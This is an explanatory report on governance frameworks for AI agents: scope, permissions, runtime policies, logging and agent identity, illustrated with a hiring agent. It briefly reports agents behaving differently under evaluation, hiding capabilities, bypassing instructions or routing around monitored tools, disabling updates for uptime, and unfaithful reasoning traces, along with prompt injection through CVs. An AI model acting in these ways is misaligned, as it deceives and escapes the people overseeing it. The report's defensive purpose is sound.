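# What AI agent governance frameworks cover: external controls, agent internals and change over time

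## The parts of an AI agent and the meaning of scope

AI agent governance frameworks are the laws, technical standards and official guidance that set conditions for making and using AI agents. An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, usually through software tools. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about a job vacancy, while an agent can read the applications, write to the applicants and put interviews in a manager's calendar. Several companies usually contribute to an agent, and frameworks differ in which company and which part of the agent they regulate. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest statute in the field, covers AI models and AI systems but does not define agents. Singapore has issued guidance specifically for agents, while California's legislation focuses on the companies that train the most capable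 models.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent outside the law either, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes. This voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead describes features that agents commonly share: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. It also lists an agent's parts, which is more useful here than a definition.

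### A hiring agent and its components

An employer that receives thousands of job applications a year might license an agent that screens each application, ranks the candidates, writes to them and schedules interviews. The software vendor that built the agent pays for access to the language model at its core, which another company, the model developer, trained and runs.

IMDA describes a real product like this, X0PA's recruitment platform. Its agents produce matching scores and a rationale for each ranking, while human recruiters make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection. X0PA trains those recruiters to expect certain failures, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path. The supply chain is typical too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

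IMDA's list has eight components. The table applies them to the hiring agent and sorts them into three layers: the agent's internals, its configuration and the external controls on it.

| Component | In the hiring agent | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads applications and writes text | Internals |
| Planning and reasoning | Working out that a missing certificate calls for an email before a ranking | Internals, though the plan appears as text |
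| Instructions | The vendor's standing prompt and the employer's criteria for the job | Configuration |
| Memory | Notes on earlier exchanges with a candidate | Configuration |
| Tools | The applicant database, email and the calendar | Configuration |
| Protocols | The standard formats through which the agent reaches those tools | Configuration |
| Controls | A bar on deleting records; a recruiter's approval before any rejection | External control |
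| Logging and monitoring | A record of every ranking, message and booking | External control |

The internals are the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations the model computes each time it runs, and the training itself. Configuration is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: instructions, memory, tools and the software that connects them. An external control is a limit or check that works without anyone looking inside the model.

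An agent's configuration and controls together determine what IMDA calls its action-space, the range of actions open to it. The calendar tool is part of the configuration, while permission to write to the calendar is a control. The vendor can therefore turn an agent that books interviews into one that only proposes times without changing the model's weights. Autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal, is a separate property that IMDA ties mainly to the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement.

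The border between model and system is less clear than the table suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found that most official definitions derive from OECD texts, and that each revision of those texts blurred the boundary further. The paper proposes narrow definitions, in which a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and a system consists of one or more models, an interface with the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. Agents are clearly systems under these definitions because they add memory, planning modules or tools to a model.

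Suppose the hiring agent's vendor adapts the licensed model by training a small add-on (an adapter) on past hiring decisions. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it holds trained parameters and cannot work alone, so the vendor has changed the internals. If the vendor instead connects a searchable archive of the same decisions for the agent to consult while it runs, the archive is part of the system and the model is unchanged. An output filter may be part of either the model or the system, depending on whether it contains trained parameters. Activations are not part of the model, because they vanish once the computation ends. They still count as internals, since anyone examining how the model arrived at a ranking has to look at them.

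### Prompts, memory and reasoning traces

Some of the most informative parts of an agent do not fit neatly inside or outside.

The vendor writes the agent's instructions in plain language, and anyone with access to the configuration can read them. But an instruction such as "never reject a candidate without a recruiter's approval" is only input to the model, and its effect depends on how the weights respond to it. If the software blocks the rejection tool until a recruiter clicks a button, the same policy holds whatever the model computes. IMDA therefore prefers structural controls to prompt-layer ones for higher-risk actions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing governance frameworks, including the AI Act and the American NIST risk framework. It argues that they assume configuration at deployment fixes an agent's working constraints, when framing,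 context and social signals can change how far an agent complies.

Memory is awkward for a different reason: the agent itself writes much of it. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) separates an agent's configuration, meaning its intended and versioned structure, from any one run of the agent. The decision to give the hiring agent a memory is part of its configuration. The agent's runs produce the notes that accumulate over six months of correspondence, and those notes feed into every later run. An employer could keep the model, prompt and tools the same and still have an agent that behaves differently in June than it did in January.

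The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. It may not show why the model reached its answer. A recruiter who reads "no forklift licence, so lower rank" will naturally take it as the reason for the ranking, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence against reading traces this way. In several experiments, researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models often used it to answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. One of the reviewed works suggests treating the trace as an "externalized computational state", closer to scratch paper than to testimony. Others found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer right, so they are not worthless.

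*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, across nine open-weight models and seven reasoning benchmarks, the point at which a model internally settled on an answer often didn't match the point at which the answer appeared in the text. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer but kept producing reasoning. The models were fairly small, between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the frequency may not carry over to the models behind commercial agents, but the same mismatch could occur in them. IMDA warns human overseers that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain an agent's actions.

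For practical purposes, prompts and memory are part of the configuration, because the vendor can read and edit both without access to the weights. A reasoning trace is an output of the internals that may be logged, and it is weaker evidence about the internals than it seems.

### Who can see which parts

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by the material they can obtain. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Grey-box access adds the deployment's logs, prompts, stored documents, tool-call records and the settings that connect them. White-box access extends to the weights, training data and training process.

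In the hiring example, the model developer has white-box access to its own model, and the vendor has grey-box access to the agent. The employer's access depends on its contract. It sees its own job criteria and whatever logs the vendor passes on, but may not see the vendor's standing prompt. IMDA treats this opacity as a risk in itself. It advises deployers to request features such as tool-call logs, and to restrict what the agent does if the supplier cannot provide them. A rejected candidate and, at first, an outside regulator have black-box access at best.

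Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The hiring agent could similarly start ranking down applicants with career gaps. The vendor could search the logs for an edited prompt or a strange memory entry just before the change, and replay old applications through the parts it controls. Only the developer could test whether the model's training was responsible. An outside regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career gap, which might firmly establish the pattern, but the regulator would still have to infer the cause.

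Even the developer may never see the vendor's prompt or the employer's notes on candidates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single actor has full visibility, and that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss. If the developer had published the model's weights, the vendor could inspect them too, though perhaps not the training data.

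Sources also differ on what counts as grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes chains of thought and some activation patterns, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun exclude the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recognises "outside-the-box" access, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) says covers development and deployment information such as code, documentation, data and the results of internal evaluations. Much regulation calls for this kind of material, and an inspector can have a lot of it without ever having run the model.

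### Four questions in the word "scope"

A company that asks whether its agent is "in scope" is asking which artefact the rule covers, which party must comply, at what stage, and above what threshold. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that legislators should specify what they regulate, who is responsible and which modifications trigger a duty.

A remedy aimed at the wrong artefact can leave the problem unsolved. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but, as Sun and colleagues point out, the data may already have been embedded in the model, which a remedy aimed at the service would not change. A Shanghai court faced the opposite situation in 2025, when it convicted two developers of a companion app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court found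 fault in what the developers had built around the model, not in the model itself.

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a model or system and place it on the market, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the vendor is the provider of the hiring system, and the employer is its deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists five duties that the Act puts on the deployer of a high-risk system: follow the developer's instructions, maintain competent human oversight, ensure the quality of input data, monitor and keep logs, and suspend the system if risks emerge. None of these duties requires the employer to know anything about the model's weights. An employer that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer. A vendor that retrains the licensed model may also become a model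 provider, although Sun and colleagues find it unclear when that happens.

The stage at which a duty applies matters because it determines who must meet it. The people who train a model may not know what it will be used for, and those responsible for it during use cannot change how it was trained. IMDA's guidance runs from design through testing to monitoring after launch, but it addresses organisations that deploy agents, so training of the underlying model mostly happens before the stages it covers.

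Thresholds determine who is exempt from a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares several kinds, including the size of the developer, the cost of the computing power used to build a model, and the model's own properties, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. It recommends choosing whichever fits the purpose of the rule. In the case of the hiring agent, a threshold on computing cost could cover the developer's model whatever it is used for, while a threshold based on use would cover the vendor's system even if it ran on a small, cheap model. Some frameworks also use the agent's degree of autonomy as a threshold.

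### Four depths of reach

Even when all four answers are known, the rule may require very little of the thing it names. It can require documentation, tests of behaviour, inspection of the internals, or internals of a certain kind.

The AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models require developers to provide information about a model, but give the companies that build on it no right to examine its weights. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, obliges the developer to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XII sets the minimum information that the hiring vendor must receive, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. This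 should give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but nothing in the list would show how the model treats a two-year gap in a CV. A developer that releases the model as open source and publishes its weights is exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so the vendor may receive the weights but less documentation.

Tests of behaviour go further. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to conduct adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to provoke failures. This duty applies to the model, but the hiring agent may behave differently once the vendor has added its prompt, tools and memory. IMDA asks deployers to test the assembled agent, including whether it calls the right tools and seeks approval when it should. Public evidence of such testing is scarce. Staufer and colleagues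 found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents they studied, and no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields.

Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its internals, when documents are insufficient for judging compliance or when it is investigating systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. However, the power comes with no standard for which weights or activations are acceptable.

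Fewer requirements specify what the internals must be like. The nearest example in the Act is Article 10, which covers the data used to train and test high-risk systems, including recruitment software. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias. If the vendor trains an adapter on the employer's past hiring decisions, those decisions must meet this standard. If the vendor only writes prompts, it is less clear what Article 10 covers. The article applies only to testing data when developing a system involves no model training, but the wording leaves unclear whether the developer's earlier training of the general model counts. If it does not count, the vendor must check the CVs it tests the agent on, but Article 10 does not cover the data used to train the general model.

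## The case for limiting what a deployed agent may do

The employer in the hiring example cannot retrain the language model inside its agent, but it can immediately withdraw the agent's permission to delete applicant records if the vendor's software offers that setting. Much of the official guidance on agents starts from what a deployer can change and concentrates on the agent's permissions.

Limiting an agent's permissions also works regardless of why the agent goes wrong. The hiring agent might try to delete a record because the model misread a recruiter's message, because an applicant hid an instruction in a CV (prompt injection), or because training gave the model an unwanted tendency. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete records, the record survives in all three cases, and the employer does not need to know which one occurred.

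Tests may not show how an agent will behave once deployed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. It adds that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities. A good test result can therefore mislead a deployer, whereas withholding a permission limits what the agent can do regardless of how it behaved in testing.

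Limits are also fairly easy to check. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant through chat apps, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold. The employer could do the same with the hiring agent. If the vendor switched to a newer model next month, the agent would still lack the right to delete.

### Deciding which tasks to hand over

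Singapore's framework, which IMDA published as version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated in June, develops this approach in detail for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four "dimensions" are roughly the jobs such an organisation has to do: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make particular people accountable for the agent, put technical controls and processes in place, and equip users to use the agent responsibly.

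For the hiring agent, accountability would include deciding which actions need a recruiter's approval and checking that recruiters properly review those actions before approving them. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or very fast approvals may indicate rubber-stamping. The technical work covers testing, a gradual rollout and monitoring. Candidates should be told at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, and should have a human to complain to. Recruiters need training in how the agent fails and enough practice to keep their own skills.

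A deployer can change many of the risk factors in the framework, such as whether the agent sees sensitive data, whether it can write to a system or only read from it, and whether someone can undo its actions. The hiring agent can reschedule a badly timed interview, but it cannot take back an email to a candidate, so its email access deserves tighter limits than its calendar access. Other factors are harder to change, including the field's tolerance for error and how much a vendor reveals about its product. IMDA says some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent.

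One of its case studies illustrates the method with Dayos, an enterprise automation company that replaced its help-desk software with an agent that handles every internal IT request. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

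| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Correcting integration mappings, diagnosing failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing; humans do the work |

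The changeover took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Those figures suggest the tiers were workable, but they don't measure how many tickets the agent got wrong. The reversibility score may also overstate how reversible access requests are. Dayos can withdraw access the agent granted by mistake, but it cannot undo what someone read in the meantime.

China has proposed a similar division of decisions. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued a policy document on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as implementation guidelines. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it distinguishes decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make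 alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. In the hiring example, the manager might choose the candidate, while the agent might need approval to send a rejection but not to propose an interview time. The document does not sort particular actions into the three classes, and much of it calls for research and standards that do not exist yet.

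The document gives regulators a larger role than Singapore's framework does. In sensitive sectors, the authorities would decide where agents may operate and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, it relies mostly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious about which tasks to delegate, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive ones. They also advise never granting agents broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, the first recommendation would rule out the hiring agent, because it handles personal data and influences who gets a job.

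### Limits in software and limits in words

A division of tasks into tiers has to be enforced. At Dayos, the agent itself reads each ticket and judges its urgency and complexity. If it mistook a permission change for a routine access request, the tiers would offer little protection unless the agent's account also lacked the right to make the change.

This is why IMDA prefers structural controls (fixed logic in the software around the model) to instructions in the prompt. The choice applies to procedures as well as permissions. If the hiring agent must check an applicant's right to work before ranking them, the vendor can ask for this in the prompt, or build a workflow in which ranking cannot start until the check is complete.

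IMDA's OpenClaw advice warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt, and the framework adds that different users tend to write such rules inconsistently. The framework makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in a fixed rule. For example, harmful content takes many forms, and another model may recognise it better than a list of banned words can. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

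A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, illustrates the strengths and limits of structural controls. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware and the agent receives only reference codes, so an attacker who took over its prompt could not extract a salary from it. The transfer limit gives weaker protection, since the agent could still make a wrong payment within the limit.

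The Five Eyes guidance applies the same thinking to security and sorts the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** come from excessive permissions. In one scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits that access and can approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made them.
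- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure setup, as when a system checks permissions once at start-up and relies on the old answer afterwards.
- **Behaviour risks** include an agent that disables security updates because it has the goal of maximising uptime and updates require a reboot.
- **Structural risks** arise when errors or malicious instructions spread between connected agents and tools.
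- **Accountability risks** arise when long chains of decisions and fragmented logs hide the cause of an action.

Behaviour risks are the most closely tied to the model itself. The other four risk categories, and most of the recommended controls, mostly concern the arrangements around it. Agents should have the fewest permissions their task requires, and the system should verify those permissions again at each request. They should use only approved tools and should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs. System designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and the agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in July, pointing to live monitoring, logs and mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent.

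Another scenario in the guidance shows why permissions matter even when an agent follows instructions perfectly. An agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A narrower permission or a mandatory approval for deleting logs would have helped.

An organisation with dozens of agents still has to work out which controls each one needs. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a method, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework covers an agent's components, the design of the wider system and the system's capabilities, meaning the kinds of action the system can take autonomously. Listing capabilities is more useful than listing tools because many search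 tools do the same job, while a single connection to a code repository can allow several different actions. The hiring agent would have the capability to manage files and data, and probably "official communication" too if it writes to candidates in the employer's name without review.

Each capability brings known risks, and each risk comes with suggested controls. The organisation scores every risk from one to five for impact and likelihood, and must address those that reach its chosen thresholds. Some controls are mandatory, some can be adapted, and the rest are recommended for high-risk systems. In a worked example, a research agent that searches the web starts with 38 applicable risks, of which 10 reach the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. A coding agent starts with 48 and ends with 25, partly because it can do more and partly because its owner sets a lower threshold. Both systems are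 hypothetical, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

### How far these controls reach into the model

These frameworks concentrate on external controls, but they also cover what happens before an agent acts. IMDA suggests logging the agent's plan and reasoning so the user can check them. It advises organisations to monitor several layers of the system, including the model's reasoning, and to test the whole workflow as well as the final output.

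A trial by Google and several Singapore government agencies shows the value of logging an agent's reasoning. In one use case, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that the application did not need. Its reasoning logs showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes presumed that it had to pass on everything it had received, so the testers could write more specific instructions. A reasoning trace may not reflect the computation behind an action, but these logs were still useful because the testers could try the fixes they suggested.

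The framework suggests using monitoring results to improve training data, but it does not call for inspecting weights or activations. This makes sense for its audience, because a company that rents access to a commercial model usually cannot see either.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, partly because they also address the companies that develop agents. They recommend adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks and difficult cases while it is still learning, and training in simulated environments, where it can learn the consequences of its actions without harming anything. They also recommend reward modelling and adversarial tests to detect agents that meet a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose, and interpretability tools to help people understand how a model reaches its decisions. They advise operators to monitor an agent's internal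 processes and reasoning, and to look for mismatches between its stated intentions and its behaviour.

These recommendations cover the model's training and perhaps its activations, but only briefly. The guidance does not specify which interpretability tools to use or what finding should stop a deployment.

GovTech's framework includes three risks that concern the model directly: someone may have tampered with it, it may be misaligned with what its users and their organisation want, or it may not be capable enough for the task. In the research agent example, only insufficient capability passes the thresholds. An organisation could therefore apply the method correctly and take no specific action against a misaligned model, though the organisation's other controls would still limit the damage it could do.

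The Chinese document mentions data poisoning and algorithm tampering, and calls for research into embedded rules and guardrails. It sets no standard for the internals of an agent's model.

### When each step is allowed but the sequence is not

Ordinary permissions cover an agent's actions one at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from combining allowed actions. Suppose a candidate tells the employer about a medical condition and asks for an adjustment to the interview. The hiring agent reads the note so that it can book a suitable room, then emails the schedule to an interviewer from an outside firm. Both actions are allowed, but together they could send medical information out of the company. Removing either permission would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job.

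Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose judging each action in light of everything the agent has done before. They define a policy as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent and its registered details, $P_i$ is the path (the steps completed so far), and $s^*$ is the action the agent proposes next. $\Sigma$ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate policy $j$. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

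One of their policies fits the medical example because it scores the same kind of action differently depending on what the agent has already read. The organisation gives each data source a sensitivity level, and the system records the highest level the agent has read during the task. If the agent then tries to send something outside the organisation, the policy scores the attempt by dividing that level by the scale's maximum. Suppose the employer's scale runs from 0 to 4, with CVs at 2 and medical notes at 4. An external email scores 2/4, or 0.5, if the agent has read only CVs, and 4/4, or 1, once it has read the medical note.

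A system usually has several policies, so Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If another policy gives a score of 0.2 because the task is running long, an email sent after the agent reads CVs gets a combined score of 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. Once the agent has read the medical note, the score is 1. The employer might let emails through below 0.7 and pause those above it for a recruiter's approval. Pausing is better than blocking outright here because the score doesn't depend on what the email says, so a message containing only the time and the room would score the same as one that revealed the diagnosis.

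Under this formula, access control is a simple policy that considers only the agent and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. A prompt makes bad sequences of actions less likely but cannot stop one, so it is not a policy in this sense.

The shared record matters when a problem involves more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution that must keep its advisory and trading sides separate. The advisory agent reads confidential information about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and only a system that monitors both would detect that information may have passed from one side to the other.

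An organisation could avoid every violation by blocking every task, so the framework sets a budget for expected violations and aims to get as much useful work as possible within it. That requires scores that correspond to real probabilities. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company building such a system, but its scores currently indicate severity, so the 0.6 in the example does not mean a 60% chance of a violation. Many minor concerns could also hold up an action that no single policy would stop, since ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

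The system can intercept an agent's action before it happens only if the employer controls the software in which the agent runs or the vendor provides a way to do so. Otherwise, the employer can apply the same policies only to the logs, after the agent has acted. In one of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD takes a blunter approach by confining agents in vendors' products to those products by default, so they cannot act freely across the company's other systems.

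### Situations the rules did not foresee

People who write rules for an agent can only forbid what they have thought of. This is a serious objection to the approach, since companies use agents precisely because agents can work out for themselves how to do a task. Kaptein and colleagues note that blocking one method may lead an agent to use another that nobody anticipated. For example, an agent that can run code might write its own function for sending email and so avoid the monitored email tool.

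One way to limit an agent is to list what it may do and refuse everything else. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if it is new and no approval policy covers it, or if the human supervisor cannot be reached. Rule writers then need to identify the acceptable actions rather than predict every bad one. This is easier for a hiring agent with three tools than for an agent that can operate a whole computer.

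Runtime controls can catch some of the remaining problems because they examine each action as it happens. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets developers approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches documentation from a website. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, which the original rule did not cover, a second check can trigger another approval request.

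The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping controls, including fixed rules, anomaly detection, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and human approval for high-impact actions. They also advise isolating agents from one another, keeping a way to return to an earlier version, and expanding access gradually. GovTech expanded access to its coding agents gradually, starting with its own staff and low-risk systems. It allowed no connections to external tool servers until it had developed controls for them.

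Layers of control help most when they fail for different reasons. A second agent running on the same model might follow the same hidden instruction as the first. Frequent approval requests tire the people who answer them, and a tired recruiter's approval adds very little protection. Still, an unfamiliar action would have to get past several checks, and isolation limits the harm if it does.

The reply is less convincing if an agent deliberately works around the controls. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan their actions to stay below the thresholds. They consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. The Five Eyes guidance, however, warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and it recommends regularly testing their ability to evade safeguards.

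Geopolitechs reports that many American experts worry that agents could get around limits on their resources, while many Chinese experts reply that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. The Chinese experts argue that people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings, access limits and shutdown mechanisms. Their argument is persuasive when the agent can't change the limit, as with a spending cap that a bank enforces, but weaker when the agent can run code in the same environment as the controls.

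Even a perfectly enforced limit doesn't ensure that an agent does its permitted work well. Suppose the hiring agent starts marking down applicants with career gaps. Its job requires permission to write scores, so it exceeds no limit. No sensitive data leaves the company, and the sequence of steps looks the same as it did the week before. A recruiter who reviews the shortlist might notice, but each ranking could seem reasonable on its own. To see the pattern, someone would have to compare the recorded scores of many applicants.

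## The case for giving agents identities and keeping records of their actions

An employer can compare the hiring agent's scores across many applicants only if it has kept the scores and knows which agent wrote them. Suppose a recruiter gave the agent her own password so that it could start work quickly. The applicant database would then record the agent's scores as hers. If she denied giving a particular score and the vendor replied that she had edited it, the employer could not tell from the database who was right.

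Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it. To hold anyone accountable for an action, investigators must be able to trace it to an agent, and then to the person or organisation the agent acted for. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their passwords. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A separate identity also lets the employer cut off the agent in an emergency without locking out the recruiter.

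None of this requires anyone to understand how the model works. The employer can trace a booking to the hiring agent whether the vendor uses a large commercial model or a small open one.

### From a credential to a log entry

Much of what is needed to give agents identities already exists, because companies have long had to give ordinary software access to their systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing identity standards to agents. It is a concept paper written for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds and documents example security systems.

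Three of the standards they list matter most for the hiring agent. OAuth lets a person give software limited access to another service without revealing a password. The software receives a token, a digital pass that sets out what it may do. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and confirms who has signed in. SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to running software rather than to people. Together they could work like this:

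1. The employer registers the agent in its identity system under its own name, with a member of staff responsible for it.
2. When the agent starts, a program such as SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, checks that it is the software the employer registered and issues it an identity.
3. A recruiter signs in through OpenID Connect and asks the agent to arrange interviews for a warehouse job. The employer's authorisation server issues an OAuth token that lets the agent read those applications and write to the calendar on her behalf until the evening.
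4. The agent settles on Tuesday at ten. It sends the request, with the token, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools.
5. The calendar server checks that the token is genuine, still valid, meant for the calendar and broad enough for the request, and then makes the booking.
6. The server logs the booking, the time, the agent's identity and the recruiter's.

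The last step fails if the agent runs under the recruiter's account, as often happens when people install agents on their own computers, because the log then shows only her name. NIST warns that this arrangement lets the agent impersonate the user and gives it all her access.

Tokens have their own weaknesses. Many developers give an agent a permanent key because it is the fastest way to get a prototype running, and anyone who obtains the key can use it. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and even in logs, so an audit trail that records them can itself cause a breach. Developers can reduce these risks by using tokens that expire quickly and cover only one service. They can also use protocols that require the sender to prove it holds a matching secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from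 misuse on 15 September.

Delegation is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. If the hiring agent asks a second agent to check references, the second agent needs some authority but should not inherit access to the calendar. NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to pass along details of the original authorisation and narrow the authority at each handover. The recruiter could then still be identified from the last agent's log.

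### How far NIST has got

The concept paper divides the problem into five areas: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging what they do, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. It covers agents inside organisations, where the organisation can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. The first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

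That exclusion matters to the hiring example because candidates have agents too. An applicant's assistant might fill in the form and negotiate an interview time with the employer's agent, and the initial project would not help the employer identify that assistant. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are the greater challenge. A company has little control over their identities and may be unable to distinguish an agent from a person who has shared a password with it. The FIDO standards group is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie an agent to its user.

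The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and now calls the systems "SI agents", short for super intelligence. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The project has promised a practice guide with working examples as its end product, but it is still collecting comments on a rolling basis, so the employer cannot yet ask its vendor to follow that guide.

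NIST is also running a wider programme, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The initiative aims for agents that "function securely on behalf of users" and work across different companies' systems. Its first pillar is to support industry-led standards through technical meetings and studies of gaps in existing standards. The initiative does not itself impose duties on anyone who makes or uses agents.

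Companies broadly support giving agents identities. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which covers responses to CAISI's request for evidence on securing agents, lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others in favour of unique agent credentials, limited authority and revocation at machine speed. It reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so their support is unsurprising. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, was more cautious in its own filing. It warned that agent systems need fine-grained answers from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing. The US government also lacks a unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to the official Doug Cossa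 in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### What an identity attaches to

The hiring agent's identity is harder to define if the vendor can change the agent. Booth and colleagues ask, without settling, whether an identity should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and whether its details should be fixed or last only for one task. The changes an employer would notice depend on how the identity is defined.

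| The identity attaches to | In the hiring example | Changes it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An account | The agent's login to the applicant database | A new model, prompt or tool behind the same login |
| A running instance | One copy of the agent's software, from start-up to shutdown | Instructions and memories that reach the copy while it runs |
| A configuration | A fingerprint of the agent's tools, and perhaps its prompt | Anything the fingerprint leaves out, such as memory |
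| A set of weights | A fingerprint of the model file | New tools, prompts or memories around the same model |

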